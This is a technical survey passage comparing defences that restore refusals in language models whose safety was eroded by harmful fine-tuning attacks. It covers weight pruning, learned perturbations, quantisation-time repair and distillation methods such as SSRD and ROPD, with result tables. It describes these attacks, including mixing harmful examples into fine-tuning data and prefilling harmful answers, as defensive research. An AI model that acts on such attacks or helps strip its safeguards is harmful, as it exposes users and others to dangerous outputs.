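A defender can lower an attacked model's rate of harmful answers by altering its weights directly, without copying any from the original model. How much this helps depends on the method. Antidote, which sets chosen weights to zero, left the model answering almost two-thirds of harmful requests in its developers' main test. Panacea, which adds a calculated change to the weights, cut the rate by about half. Q-realign, which repairs a model while compressing it, reduced rates of 40% to 51% to 8% to 11%. Changes like these can also lower the rate by damaging the model, so the task score matters as much here as the rate of harmful answers.

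### Pruning with Antidote

Pruning a model means setting some of its weights to zero. Engineers usually prune the weights that matter least, to make a model smaller and faster. With Antidote, Huang and colleagues instead remove the weights that matter most when the model processes harmful text. They wanted a repair that would work whatever the training settings, because they had seen earlier defences fail at high learning rates or in long training.

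They run a set $D$ of harmful question-answer pairs through the attacked model and give each weight $w_j$ a score borrowed from research on compression:

$$h_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{X \in D} |w_j| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2.$$

Here $X_j$ is the input that the weight multiplies, and its norm $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ measures that input's strength over the whole example. Antidote then sets the top-scoring fraction $\alpha$ of weights to zero. A weight of 0.5 with an input norm of 2 scores 1.0, and a weight of 0.9 with an input norm of 0.5 scores 0.45. If Antidote removes only one of them, it removes the smaller weight, because that weight's input is four times as strong on harmful text.

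In the main test, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on film reviews mixed with harmful data, which made up 20% of the total. Antidote lowered the share of harmful answers from 79.4% to 64.6%, so the repaired model still answered most harmful requests. It also lowered accuracy on the reviews from 95.18% to 93.35%. This weakly aligned model gave 52.3% harmful answers even after clean fine-tuning, so Antidote removed a little over half of the increase caused by the harmful data. Applied to the cleanly fine-tuned model, Antidote left the rate at about 52%.

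Antidote met the aim of working across training settings, at least for safety. As the harmful fraction rose from 0.05 to 0.5, the repaired model's harmful rate stayed between 61.2% and 64.6%. After one to 40 epochs of training on mathematics problems, the rate was between 61.5% and 66.8%, compared with 76.5% to 79.9% without a repair. However, the repair reduced the model's skill much more on mathematics, where it lost between 25% and 43% of its accuracy, depending on the number of epochs.

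Pruning more weights doesn't solve the problem. The main result seems to come from removing 10% of the weights, although Huang and colleagues give 20% as their default. Removing 15% lowered the rate of harmful answers to 58.9% and accuracy to 91.1%. Removing 25% lowered harmful answers by only two more points and accuracy by another 11.

Zhang, He and colleagues tested Antidote on a better-aligned model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, after fine-tuning it on SQL data alone. Antidote lowered the attack success rate from 15.4% to 10.8%, but it also lowered the SQL score from 99.4 to 92.5.

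### Harmful weights or merely important ones

Huang and colleagues describe the weights they remove as harmful, but a high score doesn't establish that. A weight scores highly if it is large and receives strong inputs while the model reads or writes harmful text. Weights that the model needs for grammar, or for understanding any question, could easily score highly too. The score also doesn't reflect the direction of a weight's effect, so a weight that pushes the model towards refusing can score as highly as one that pushes it towards complying.

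Huang and colleagues' checks suggest that importance explains most of the effect. They recomputed the scores using different data and averaged the results over four fractions of harmful data. The pruned models gave harmful answers to 67.4% of requests with scores from harmful examples and 68.5% with scores from harmless task data. Removing the weights chosen using harmless data therefore worked almost as well.

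In another check, Huang and colleagues used no data, so the score depended only on the size of each weight. Pruning the largest weights gave a harmful rate of 72.1%, compared with 69.3% when they used 1,000 harmful examples to choose the weights. Unrepaired models scored about 78% to 79% at the default settings, so if the same settings applied here, most of the improvement required no information about harm. Huang and colleagues conclude that the harmful examples are necessary, but these results support only the weaker claim that the examples help a little.

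In Antidote's favour, pruning brought the model's activations on safety examples closer to those of the aligned model, so it apparently reverses some of what fine-tuning did. But this could happen even if many of the removed weights had nothing specifically to do with harm.

A more selective score can find weights that harmful answers depend on, at least in models that nobody has attacked. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, keep the sign that Antidote discards:

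$$I_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\left[W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_{ij}}\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a harmful answer. Setting the weight to zero changes that loss by roughly $-I_{ij}$. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1, so removing it raises the loss and makes the harmful answer less likely. If the gradient is +0.2, removing the same weight makes the harmful answer more likely. Orgad and colleagues prune only weights with strongly negative scores, and they spare any that also matter for ordinary instructions.

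Removing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-weight model, sharply reduced harmful answers. The pruned models often refused even when the researchers had written the opening of a harmful answer for them. Removing random weights of similar size or the next-ranked weights did not have this effect. Removing weights chosen using one kind of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers about other kinds, such as hate speech.

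Orgad and colleagues pruned aligned models to study how they work, not to repair attacked ones, so their results don't show that a better score would fix Antidote. When they fine-tuned the pruned models on harmful examples, most of the ability to give harmful answers returned. The pruned models also refused more harmless questions, including ordinary requests for financial advice. Still, the experiment shows what would count as evidence for "harmful weights", namely a small set of weights whose removal has an effect that removing similar weights does not.

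### Adding a learned perturbation with Panacea

An even cruder repair is to add random noise to the weights. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on mathematics problems and harmful examples. More noise led to fewer harmful answers, but also fewer correct ones. At the highest noise level tested, accuracy fell from about 16% to 0.7%.

Panacea replaces the noise with a perturbation, a small change $\varepsilon$ to the weights, aimed at the harmful behaviour. Let $h(w)$ be the loss on harmful question-answer pairs that the defender holds, and $g(w)$ the loss on the customer's data, which may include the attacker's examples. The method looks for weights $w$ and a perturbation $\varepsilon$ that achieve

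$$\max_{w}\ \max_{\lVert \varepsilon \rVert \le \rho}\ \lambda\big(h(w+\varepsilon) - h(w)\big) - g(w).$$

The last term is ordinary fine-tuning, since making $-g(w)$ large makes the customer's loss small. The term in brackets rewards weights for which a change of limited size $\rho$ would make harmful answers much less likely. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

Each training step goes as follows.

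1. Compute the gradient $\nabla g(w)$ on a batch of the customer's data.
2. Compute the gradient $\nabla h(w)$ on a batch of harmful pairs.
3. Set the perturbation to $\varepsilon = \rho\,\nabla h(w) / \lVert \nabla h(w) \rVert$.
4. Compute the harmful gradient again at the shifted weights, giving $\nabla h(w+\varepsilon)$.
5. Replace $w$ with $w + \eta\big[\lambda\big(\nabla h(w+\varepsilon) - \nabla h(w)\big) - \nabla g(w)\big]$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

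After the last step, the defender adds the most recent $\varepsilon$ to the weights and deploys the model. Step 3 applies Vaccine's formula to weights instead of activations.

A model with two weights shows why perturbing along the gradient works better than adding random noise. If the harmful gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, and with $\rho = 1$ the perturbation is (0.6, 0.8). To a first approximation, the harmful loss rises by $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$, the most possible for a change of this length. In a full-sized model, a random change of the same length is almost at right angles to the gradient and barely affects the harmful loss. Noise therefore has to be far larger to have the same effect, which reduces performance on the task.

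Wang and colleagues compared Panacea with Antidote on models they had first aligned and then fine-tuned on mathematics. Each cell gives the percentage of harmful answers, then the percentage of mathematics problems solved.

| Harmful fraction | No repair | Antidote | Panacea |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.2 / 16.4 | 2.3 / 17.9 | 1.8 / 15.0 |
| 0.05 | 27.5 / 16.0 | 14.0 / 16.2 | 9.9 / 16.3 |
| 0.1 | 45.8 / 16.2 | 27.2 / 15.3 | 20.1 / 16.7 |
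| 0.2 | 67.0 / 15.2 | 35.3 / 16.2 | 34.8 / 16.2 |

Panacea roughly halved the harm and preserved the skill, but at the highest fraction of harmful data in the table it was hardly better than Antidote. When half the fine-tuning data was harmful, 65.5% of a Panacea model's answers were still harmful.

Antidote also did much better here than in its developers' own tests. The models tested here started out safer and were fine-tuned on fewer examples at a lower learning rate. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* similarly reports, from its own experiments, that a defence's success depends on the model's architecture and how well aligned the model is.

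Panacea's results on other models varied widely. On Google's chat model Gemma 2 9B, it reduced harmful answers from 54.4% to 15.6% and raised mathematics accuracy from 77.0% to 80.3%. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, it reduced harmful answers only from 47.2% to 35.7%, and mathematics accuracy fell from 20.0% to 17.2%. The source of the harmful data may matter too. When the attacker and defender used harmful examples from different collections, Panacea reduced harmful answers from 74.6% to 11.7% if 5% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, but only from 84.8% to 41.7% if 10% was.

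Nearly all the reduction in harm comes from the final step, which adds the perturbation $\varepsilon$ to the weights. In the mathematics test with a harmful fraction of 0.1, this step cut the rate of harmful answers from 44.3% to 20.1%. Weakening the special training by reducing $\lambda$ to a tenth of its usual value raised the final rate only to 22.5%. A larger perturbation removes more harm but also lowers accuracy. Doubling $\varepsilon$ reduced the harmful rate to 8.3% and accuracy from 16.7% to 15.1%, while multiplying it by five reduced them to 2.1% and 6.3%.

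As published, Panacea computes the perturbation alongside the customer's training, so a provider who controls the fine-tuning run can use it, but someone who has only the finished model cannot. The small effect of $\lambda$ suggests that they might still be able to compute a useful perturbation from the finished weights and a set of harmful examples. Panacea also lengthened fine-tuning from 0.17 to 0.42 hours in Wang and colleagues' setup, because every step needs two extra gradients.

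### Security Vectors, a forerunner

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) add weights before fine-tuning and remove them afterwards, rather than adding something afterwards to undo harm. In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, they call these weights security vectors. They first train a LoRA adapter on 100 harmful examples, which makes the model answer harmful requests. They leave this adapter switched on during the customer's fine-tuning but update only the model's own weights, and then they remove the adapter.

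The method works because, with the adapter on, the model already gives harmful answers a high probability, so training on them produces only small updates. The task examples are still new to the model, and it learns them as usual.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B-Chat to memorise facts about 100 invented people and present them in a set format, with harmful examples mixed into the data. After training with 1,000 harmful examples, 54% of the ordinary model's answers to harmful requests received the worst harm rating, compared with 0% for the model with the security vectors. The model with the vectors also answered all the questions about the invented people correctly. Those questions came from the training set, so they tested only memorisation and didn't test whether the model could learn a skill such as writing SQL for new questions.

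The defence weakened when the customer's learning rate was five times the one used to train the adapter. Training a new adapter at the higher rate restored the defence, and a provider that sets the learning rate could easily do this. The adapter's training examples and most of the harmful examples in the tests came from the same collection, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker with different data.

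Security Vectors prevents the damage, whereas Panacea lets the model learn from the harmful examples and then pushes it away from them. Wang and colleagues argue that Panacea, their method, has an advantage because it directly maximises the harmful loss, while removing an adapter, as Security Vectors does, doesn't guarantee a large increase in that loss. Both methods need control of the training run.

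### Repair during quantisation

Companies often compress a model by quantising it before deployment, and this step offers another chance to repair it. Quantisation rounds each number to one of a limited set of levels so that it can be stored in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. If the levels are 0.01 apart, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.24. Eight bits allow 256 levels, so the software has to set the range they cover. A narrow range gives finer steps but clips the largest weights to the edge of the range. The software can also rescale a layer's inputs and weights in opposite directions, which leaves their product unchanged but alters the rounding errors.

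Software normally chooses these settings to keep the compressed model's outputs close to the original's. Q-realign, a method from Tan and colleagues, also uses them to restore refusals. It aims to widen the gap between activations for harmful and harmless prompts, which the researchers had found shrinks during fine-tuning.

They first train a linear probe for each layer of the aligned model, using 500 harmless and 500 harmful examples. The probe computes a score $a \cdot h + b$ from the activation $h$, and a positive score means that the prompt looks harmful. Next, they quantise the attacked model one layer at a time on 150 harmful prompts and 50 harmless ones, choosing the range and scaling settings that minimise the average of

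$$(1-y)\,\lVert Wh - \hat{W}\hat{h} \rVert^2 \;+\; y\,\lambda \log\!\big(1 + e^{-(a \cdot \hat{h} + b)}\big).$$

Hats mark quantised values, and $y$ is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The first term applies only to harmless prompts and keeps the layer's output as it was. The second applies only to harmful prompts and moves the activation further onto the harmful side of the probe's boundary. Raising a harmful prompt's probe score from −1 to 2 reduces its contribution to the loss from $1.31\lambda$ to $0.13\lambda$. The method never trains the model on a refusal, and relies on it to refuse once the activation is clearly on the harmful side.

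Tan and colleagues tested Q-realign on mixed attacks. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca data in which up to 20% of the examples were harmful, then quantised the weights and activations to 8 bits. The table shows the percentage of harmful answers.

| Harmful fraction | No defence | Safety prompt | Panacea | Q-realign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 40.4 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 7.9 |
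| 0.1 | 44.2 | 15.0 | 21.4 | 8.7 |
| 0.2 | 51.0 | 19.6 | 41.4 | 11.0 |

Accuracy on general-knowledge questions averaged 47.9% without a defence and 47.2% with Q-realign. That average is weak evidence about any specific skill, but accuracy also fell only slightly on narrower tasks. On film reviews, harmful answers fell from 56.5% to 12.7% and accuracy from 94.1% to 93.0%. On mathematics, harmful answers fell from 21.5% to 3.5% and accuracy from 27.3% to 26.6%. Q-realign also worked on Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B, where it reduced harmful answers from above 60% to 4.0% and 5.8% respectively.

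The defence in the safety-prompt column takes almost no extra work. The provider fine-tunes the model without a safety instruction, then adds one to the system prompt at deployment. This achieved most of the reduction that Q-realign did, without changing the weights after training. Like a run-time guard, though, it protects only people who use the model through software that applies it.

Q-realign also bears on whether the signal of harm that survives in a fine-tuned model can restore its refusals, a question Cao and colleagues left open. After Q-realign's repair, harmful and harmless activations were further apart at most layers, and decoding from the middle and later layers produced many more refusals. This suggests that the attacked model's refusal mechanism still works, and that strengthening the signal can trigger it.

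It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from ordinary quantisation. Tan and colleagues' main text implies that the undefended models in the comparison were not quantised, but their appendix describes them as quantised in the standard way. If the appendix is right, quantisation alone doesn't restore refusals.

Tan and colleagues also show that a broken model can look safe. When they chose the settings using only harmful prompts, the harmful rate dropped sharply, but the model wrote incoherent text. Reducing both weights and activations to 4 bits lowered harmful answers to 2.9% and general-knowledge accuracy to 28.4%, and also made the text less coherent. They treat these low harmful rates as meaningless. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, the model remained usable, with 13.6% harmful answers and 45.4% accuracy. Low harmful rates after adding random noise or pruning heavily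 call for the same caution, because a judge that looks for harmful content will pass gibberish.

Q-realign can run on a single consumer graphics card. On an RTX 4090, it repaired a 7-billion-weight model in about 40 minutes and needed 7 gigabytes of graphics memory. On a slower workstation card, it took 1.4 hours, while Panacea added 33.8 hours to a 14.5-hour fine-tuning run. Tan and colleagues estimate that one RTX 4090 could handle models with up to 30 billion weights, but they tested none larger than 9 billion.

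### What each method requires

The times in the table are for models with 7 billion weights. They come from different machines, so only large differences mean much.

| Method | Harmful data | Control of fine-tuning | Original aligned model | Extra computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antidote | 1,000 to 2,000 questions with harmful answers | No | No | About 2 minutes on a data-centre card |
| Panacea | 1,000 questions with harmful answers | Yes | Only as the starting point for training | 15 minutes for a short run, and more for longer ones |
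| Q-realign | About 650 harmful prompts, without answers | No | Yes, to train the probes | About 40 minutes on a consumer card |

A provider can meet all these requirements. Q-realign has the best results, though only in its developers' own tests, and it suits a provider that already planned to quantise the model. The repair exists only in the quantised copy, so the provider would have to keep the full-precision version out of use.

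For someone who has adopted a finished model, the choice depends mainly on whether the original is available. If it is, Q-realign is an alternative to selective weight restoration, which also needs the original, but Tan and colleagues did not compare the two. Without the original, Antidote is the only one of the three that a defender can use as published. Training on a single refusal doesn't need the original either, and in Zhang, He and colleagues' comparison it made the model safer than Antidote did, preserved more of the SQL skill and took half the time.

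## Can the original model teach the damaged one to refuse again?

In most published tests, it can. The defender trains the attacked model to reproduce the original model's predictions on harmful prompts, which is called distillation. The best-tested version, ROPD, reduced an attacked Llama 2 model's share of harmful answers from 62.1% to 2.4%, while the model's SQL score rose slightly, from 61.1% to 62.6%. The defender in that test used the same prompt template as the attacker. ROPD also needs the original model and training examples correctly sorted into harmful and ordinary ones.

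### Learning from a teacher's probabilities

Supervised fine-tuning gives the model one correct token at each position. In distillation, a second model, the teacher, supplies a probability for every possible token, and the model in training, the student, learns to match them. If the teacher gives token $v$ the probability $q_t(v)$ at position $t$ and the student gives it $p_t(v)$, a common loss is the KL divergence

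$$D_{\text{KL}}(q_t \,\|\, p_t) = \sum_v q_t(v) \log \frac{q_t(v)}{p_t(v)}.$$

The teacher's probabilities give the student more information at each position than a written refusal does. If the refusal starts with "I", the text shows only that word, while the probabilities also show how likely "Sorry" or "Unfortunately" would have been.

There are two ways to choose the text for comparing the models. In off-policy distillation, the student learns from answers written by the teacher or someone else. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores each token. Thinking Machines Lab argues for on-policy distillation, because a student trained only on text it didn't write never learns to recover from its own mistakes.

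Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* (October 2025) describes a repair much like realignment. The company fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of internal documents and chat data, which raised its score on questions about the documents from 18% to 36% but lowered its instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation on general chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher, then raised instruction-following to 83%, recovering most of the loss, and the document score to 41%. The damage was mild, though, and nobody had trained the model to misbehave.

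### Matching activations with SSRD

Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Misalignment Against Large Language Models*, match the two models' activations instead of their probabilities. Their method, self-supervised representation defense (SSRD), runs $n$ harmful prompts through the original model and records the final-layer activation at the last token of each prompt, $h_0(x_i)$. It then trains a LoRA adapter on the attacked model to bring its own activations, $h_\theta(x_i)$, back to those values:

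$$L_{\text{SSRD}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert h_\theta(x_i) - h_0(x_i) \rVert_1.$$

The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between the two lists of numbers. The model computes the first token of its answer from this activation, so SSRD comes close to distilling the original model at that one position. Selective weight restoration is also meant to return harmful prompts' activations to their original values, but it matches only their average, at an earlier layer, and copies weights instead of training them.

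SSRD needs only 50 harmful prompts, without answers. Gong and colleagues compared it with supervised training on 1,000 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. The table shows the percentage of 50 test questions that the models answered harmfully. The attacks used 100 harmful examples and no task data.

| Model and attack | Original | Attacked | Supervised repair | SSRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, full fine-tuning | 2 | 86 | 64 | 6 |
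| Llama 2 7B, LoRA | 2 | 86 | 66 | 26 |
| Beaver 7B, full fine-tuning | 40 | 90 | 60 | 40 |
| Mistral 7B, full fine-tuning | 64 | 96 | 77 | 85 |

SSRD also brought Llama-3-8B from 86% back to its original 6%. It failed on Mistral, which Gong and colleagues attribute to that model's weak original alignment. The original Mistral answered 64% of the questions, and the damaged model still answered more than that after SSRD.

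SSRD's lead in the table is partly due to the poor data used for the supervised repair. When Gong and colleagues applied that repair to a Llama model they had fine-tuned on harmless mathematics, harmful answers rose from 10% to 61%. The "safe" answers had evidently taught the model to answer harmful requests rather than refuse them. Zhang, Li and colleagues found much the same when they applied repair to undamaged models using merely safer answers.

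The mathematics model is also the only test in that study of whether SSRD preserves a fine-tuned skill. Fine-tuning had raised accuracy from 23.1% to 28.7%, and after SSRD it was 28.2%. Nothing in the loss protects the skill, so it probably survived because SSRD requires so little training.

Gong and colleagues also attacked and repaired the same models three times in a row. SSRD kept working in most cases, and each new attack did somewhat less damage than the last, with Mistral again the exception. A provider could face repeated attacks like these if a customer keeps returning with harmful data.

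### Two teachers and a routing rule

Guo and colleagues proposed routing-based on-policy distillation (ROPD) in July 2026. It adds a second teacher to protect the skill.

1. Freeze the original model $M_0$ as the safety teacher and the attacked model $M_a$ as the task teacher. Start the student as another copy of $M_a$.
2. Collect ordinary task examples and harmful ones, label each by its source, and put them all in the defender's own prompt template.
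3. At every token of a harmful example, compare the student's probabilities with the safety teacher's. At every token of a task example, compare them with the task teacher's.
4. Update the student to reduce the differences, and go through the data twice.

Step 3 is the routing. In symbols, the target at position $t$ of example $x$ is

$$q_t(\cdot) = \begin{cases} P_{M_0}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } x \text{ is labelled harmful,} \\ P_{M_a}(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) & \text{if } x \text{ is labelled task.} \end{cases}$$

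A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, most of them with almost no probability. ROPD therefore compares only the teacher's $K$ most likely tokens one by one, with $K = 50$ in the main recipe, and lumps the rest into a single "tail". Number the teacher's top tokens from 1 to $K$, write $q_i$ and $p_i$ for the teacher's and the student's probability of token $i$, and let $q_{\text{tail}}$ and $p_{\text{tail}}$ be the total that each model gives to everything else. The loss at one position is then

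$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} q_i \log\frac{q_i}{p_i} + q_{\text{tail}} \log\frac{q_{\text{tail}}}{p_{\text{tail}}}.$$

Suppose $K = 2$ and the answer to a harmful request is about to begin. The safety teacher gives "I" a probability of 0.90 and "Sorry" 0.07, which leaves 0.03 for the tail. The student gives "I" 0.10, "Sorry" 0.20 and the tail 0.70, most of it on "Sure". The loss is

$$0.90\log\frac{0.90}{0.10} + 0.07\log\frac{0.07}{0.20} + 0.03\log\frac{0.03}{0.70} \approx 1.98 - 0.07 - 0.09 \approx 1.81.$$

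Almost all of it comes from the missing probability on "I". Training raises that token's probability and lowers the other two entries. The loss lowers the probabilities within the tail in proportion, so "Sure" becomes less likely along with the other tail tokens.

Lumping the low-probability tokens together loses little information if the top tokens hold nearly all the probability. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* reports that when on-policy distillation succeeds, a small set of tokens shared by the teacher and student holds 97% to 99% of the probability.

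The student starts as an exact copy of the task teacher, so the task half of the loss is zero until the refusal training begins to change the weights. From then on, it pulls the student back toward the task teacher wherever that training has changed how it performs the task. The task half cannot restore any refusals, so all the repair has to come from the safety teacher. Distillation on harmless tasks can even weaken refusals, as *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found for several families of aligned models.

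### Results with the attacker's template

Guo and colleagues tested ROPD on the same three attacked SQL models as soft-SFT. The table shows the results when the attack, repair and test all used the model's native chat template. Each cell gives the percentage of 700 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully, then the percentage of SQL queries that match exactly.

| Repair | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
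|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 / 61.1 | 61.6 / 69.6 | 63.3 / 69.3 |
| Soft-SFT | 6.3 / 35.8 | 30.3 / 64.2 | 28.7 / 63.4 |
| Selective weight restoration | 30.9 / 58.8 | 13.3 / 68.5 | 5.4 / 67.6 |
| RESTA | 6.3 / 60.0 | 14.9 / 69.4 | 5.6 / 68.6 |
| SSRD | 3.1 / 58.2 | 12.1 / 67.1 | 5.3 / 66.1 |
| ROPD | 2.4 / 62.6 | 7.9 / 69.6 | 5.3 / 68.9 |
| *Original model* | *1.7 / 0.0* | *9.3 / 0.0* | *2.4 / 0.0* |

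ROPD had the lowest or joint-lowest harmful rate on every model and the best SQL score of any repair. Its lead was small on Gemma, where RESTA came within 0.3 points on both measures, and larger on Qwen. The results on other tasks were similar. On chat summaries, ROPD reduced the Llama model's harmful answers from 61.1% to 1.6%, while the word-overlap score went from 0.431 to 0.430. After ROPD, harmful rates on chat summaries and Bash commands were in the single digits or low teens for all three models.

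Selective weight restoration did far worse on Llama here than in the test by its developers, Yang and colleagues, where it brought an attacked SQL model down to 0.1%. Guo and colleagues kept each rival method's published settings, which may not suit a model attacked in a different way. ROPD's larger advantage was that it depended less on knowing the attacker's template, though it still depended on it somewhat.

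ROPD's student will probably not end up much safer than its safety teacher, and it may end up less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained models on about 28,000 refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini and suggests that distillation can magnify a teacher's small flaws. The Gemma results are consistent with this, since the original model answered 2.4% of harmful questions and the repaired model answered 5.3%. But the repaired Qwen model answered slightly fewer than its original, so distillation doesn't always magnify a teacher's flaws.

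### What the task teacher contributes

Guo and colleagues repeated the Llama repair with a different task teacher, and again without one. The attack and the repair both used a minimal template in this experiment.

| Task teacher | SQL, minimal template | Harmful, minimal template | SQL, native template | Harmful, native template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked model (standard ROPD) | 60.7% | 20.1% | 61.7% | 2.4% |
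| Model trained on clean SQL data | 69.2% | 25.3% | 66.7% | 2.4% |
| None, and no task data | 56.3% | 23.0% | 53.6% | 1.9% |

The original model answers 18.6% of harmful prompts under the minimal template, so the student's 20.1% is only 1.5 percentage points worse than its teacher's rate.

Dropping the task teacher lowered the SQL score from 60.7% to 56.3%, a surprisingly small loss since nothing then protected the skill. Training on the safety teacher's probabilities apparently disturbs the weights less than soft-SFT, which cut the Llama model's SQL score to 35.8% in the main comparison.

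A clean task teacher raised the score to 69.2%. Guo and colleagues still recommend using the attacked model as the teacher, because a clean one requires another training run. A stronger reason is that anyone who can make a clean teacher could probably deploy it and skip the distillation.

The ablation shows no sign that using the attacked model as ROPD's task teacher helps to preserve the student's habit of complying with harmful requests. Replacing the attacked teacher with a clean one left harmful answers at 2.4% under the native template and raised them under the minimal one. The risk was plausible even with harmless SQL examples, because in subliminal learning a student picks up a teacher's traits from unrelated output, such as number sequences. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) notes that this happens mainly when the two models share the same starting weights,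 and ROPD's student starts out identical to its task teacher. The ablation tests this risk directly and its result favours ROPD, but it covers only one model and one task.

### Data and computing time

Guo and colleagues also varied the amount of repair data for the Llama SQL model, again with the native template throughout.

| Task examples | Harmful examples | Harmful answers | SQL exact match | Minutes |
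|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 256 | 17.6% | 55.3% | 7.2 |
| 1,250 | 250 | 2.4% | 62.6% | 15.3 |
| 2,500 | 750 | 9.3% | 61.9% | 26.2 |
| 5,000 | 1,500 | 1.8% | 63.4% | 62.6 |

The researchers conclude that 1,500 examples are enough, and that more data mainly improves the SQL score. The rates of harmful answers follow a less clear pattern. The first two runs used almost the same number of harmful examples, yet one left seven times as many harmful answers as the other. Tripling the harmful examples then raised the number of harmful answers from 17 to 65 out of 700.

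Some of this is probably variation between training runs. After two other attacks on the same model, repairs with the native template gave 2.1% and 2.3%, so the 9.3% looks like the outlier. The 17.6% may have a different cause, because the smallest dataset also gave the student only a third as many updates as the next smallest. Repeating each run a few times would settle both questions. Until then, a defender should test the repaired model and be ready to train it again, instead of trusting that a given amount of data will work.

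On Gemma 2 9B with Bash commands, ROPD took 15.7 minutes, about as long as soft-SFT (13.1) and RESTA (12.1). SSRD took 4.5 minutes, and selective weight restoration took 117.9. SSRD also needs only 50 prompts and no task data, which makes its results in the main comparison impressive. A defender who is short of time and knows the attacker's template could reasonably try SSRD first.

### Harmful examples with the wrong label

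ROPD chooses a teacher for each example based only on the example's label. If a harmful request is among the task examples, the student learns from the attacked model, which complies with the request. The student already matches that teacher, so the example helps preserve the harmful behaviour that the safety teacher is meant to remove.

This matters most to a defender whose only task data is the attacker's dataset, and the size of the problem depends on how much of that dataset is harmful. In Yang and colleagues' SQL mixture, 1.9% of the examples are harmful, so a random draw of 1,250 would contain about 24 harmful examples. The defender's own collection would add 250 correctly labelled ones, and the safety teacher would probably have more influence. In Yang and colleagues' toxicity-detection mixture, 23% of the examples are harmful, so the same draw would contain about 285, more than the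 defender's 250.

Guo and colleagues didn't test mislabelled data. Even an imperfect filter would help. One that missed a quarter of the harmful requests, as GPT-4o did in Yang and colleagues' test, would leave about six of them in the SQL sample. The defender could also run every task request through the original model and discard any it refuses. Neither check would reliably catch harm an attacker disguised as ordinary task data, so the safest course is to write new task examples.

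*EOPSA* (2026), a method for strengthening a model's safety training, depends on labels even more directly. Its teacher receives a hidden hint with each question. For harmful data, the hint is an instruction to refuse. For benign data, it is an instruction not to refuse or add a warning. If a harmful request were mislabeled as benign, the teacher would therefore be instructed to answer it.

### Recorded answers and the student's own

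ROPD as published compares the models' probabilities on stored prompts and answers. The student never generates text during training, so the method isn't on-policy in the usual sense, despite its name. The defender could compute both teachers' probabilities once and reuse them, but relying on stored text also limits what the student can learn.

Each stored harmful example contains an answer as well as a request. If the answer is harmful, the safety teacher gives useful guidance at the start but less later on. Alignment is shallow, so an aligned model often continues a harmful answer that is already under way, and a student that copies its probabilities learns to do the same. If the stored answer is a refusal, the student gets no training in stopping an answer that has already gone wrong. Sampling from the student would at least focus the training on the harmful openings it actually produces.

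*Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of distillation directly, though not on attacked models. The main teacher was SafeLM-1.7B, whose developers had built safety into its pretraining by rewriting risky web pages as safer text and refusals. The students were ordinary models of the same size that also received standard safety training. The researchers then fine-tuned each student on harmless mathematics problems and measured the attack success rate before and after.

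| Distillation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Off-policy, SafeLM as teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| On-policy, ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% |
| On-policy, SafeLM as teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% |

All four students looked safe at first, and only the last one mostly stayed safe. The off-policy version also used a different form of the KL divergence, so the comparison changes two things at once. ROPD resembles the off-policy version in both respects.

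Sampling alone may not make ROPD's repairs last, because ROPD's safety teacher is an ordinary safety-trained model, and on-policy distillation from that kind of teacher gained nothing here. When 10% of the later fine-tuning data was harmful, even the best student gave harmful answers to 51.0% of a separate set of harmful questions, compared with 57.4% for the undistilled model. When 20% of the data was harmful, the student's advantage disappeared.

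Sampling answers from the damaged model could also reduce the number of prompts a repair needs, because the defender can train on many answers to each prompt instead of one stored answer. Thinking Machines Lab trained a student model on thousands of its own answers to a single mathematics prompt, and the student roughly matched its teacher's score on a mathematics competition.

### Other teachers

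The repair that Bach and colleagues tested after harmless fine-tuning is also partly distillation, with a teacher built by exaggeration. The teacher combines the aligned and base models' scores for each token:

$$z_{\text{teacher}} = 1.2\,z_{\text{aligned}} - 0.2\,z_{\text{base}}.$$

A token that scores 3 in the aligned model and 1 in the base model scores 3.4 in the teacher, so the student learns an exaggerated version of the changes made by safety training. Bach and colleagues also tested Safe LoRA. On Llama 3.1, 11.0% of answers were still harmful after Safe LoRA, compared with 1.0% after their own repair. On Llama 2, Safe LoRA did slightly better, at 0.0% compared with 0.3%. When an attacker wrote the start of the answer, models protected by three other methods failed 69% to 73% of the time, compared with 44.5% for Bach and colleagues' repair. This is some evidence that distillation can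 affect more than the opening words of an answer, though their extra penalty on certain tokens may explain the difference.

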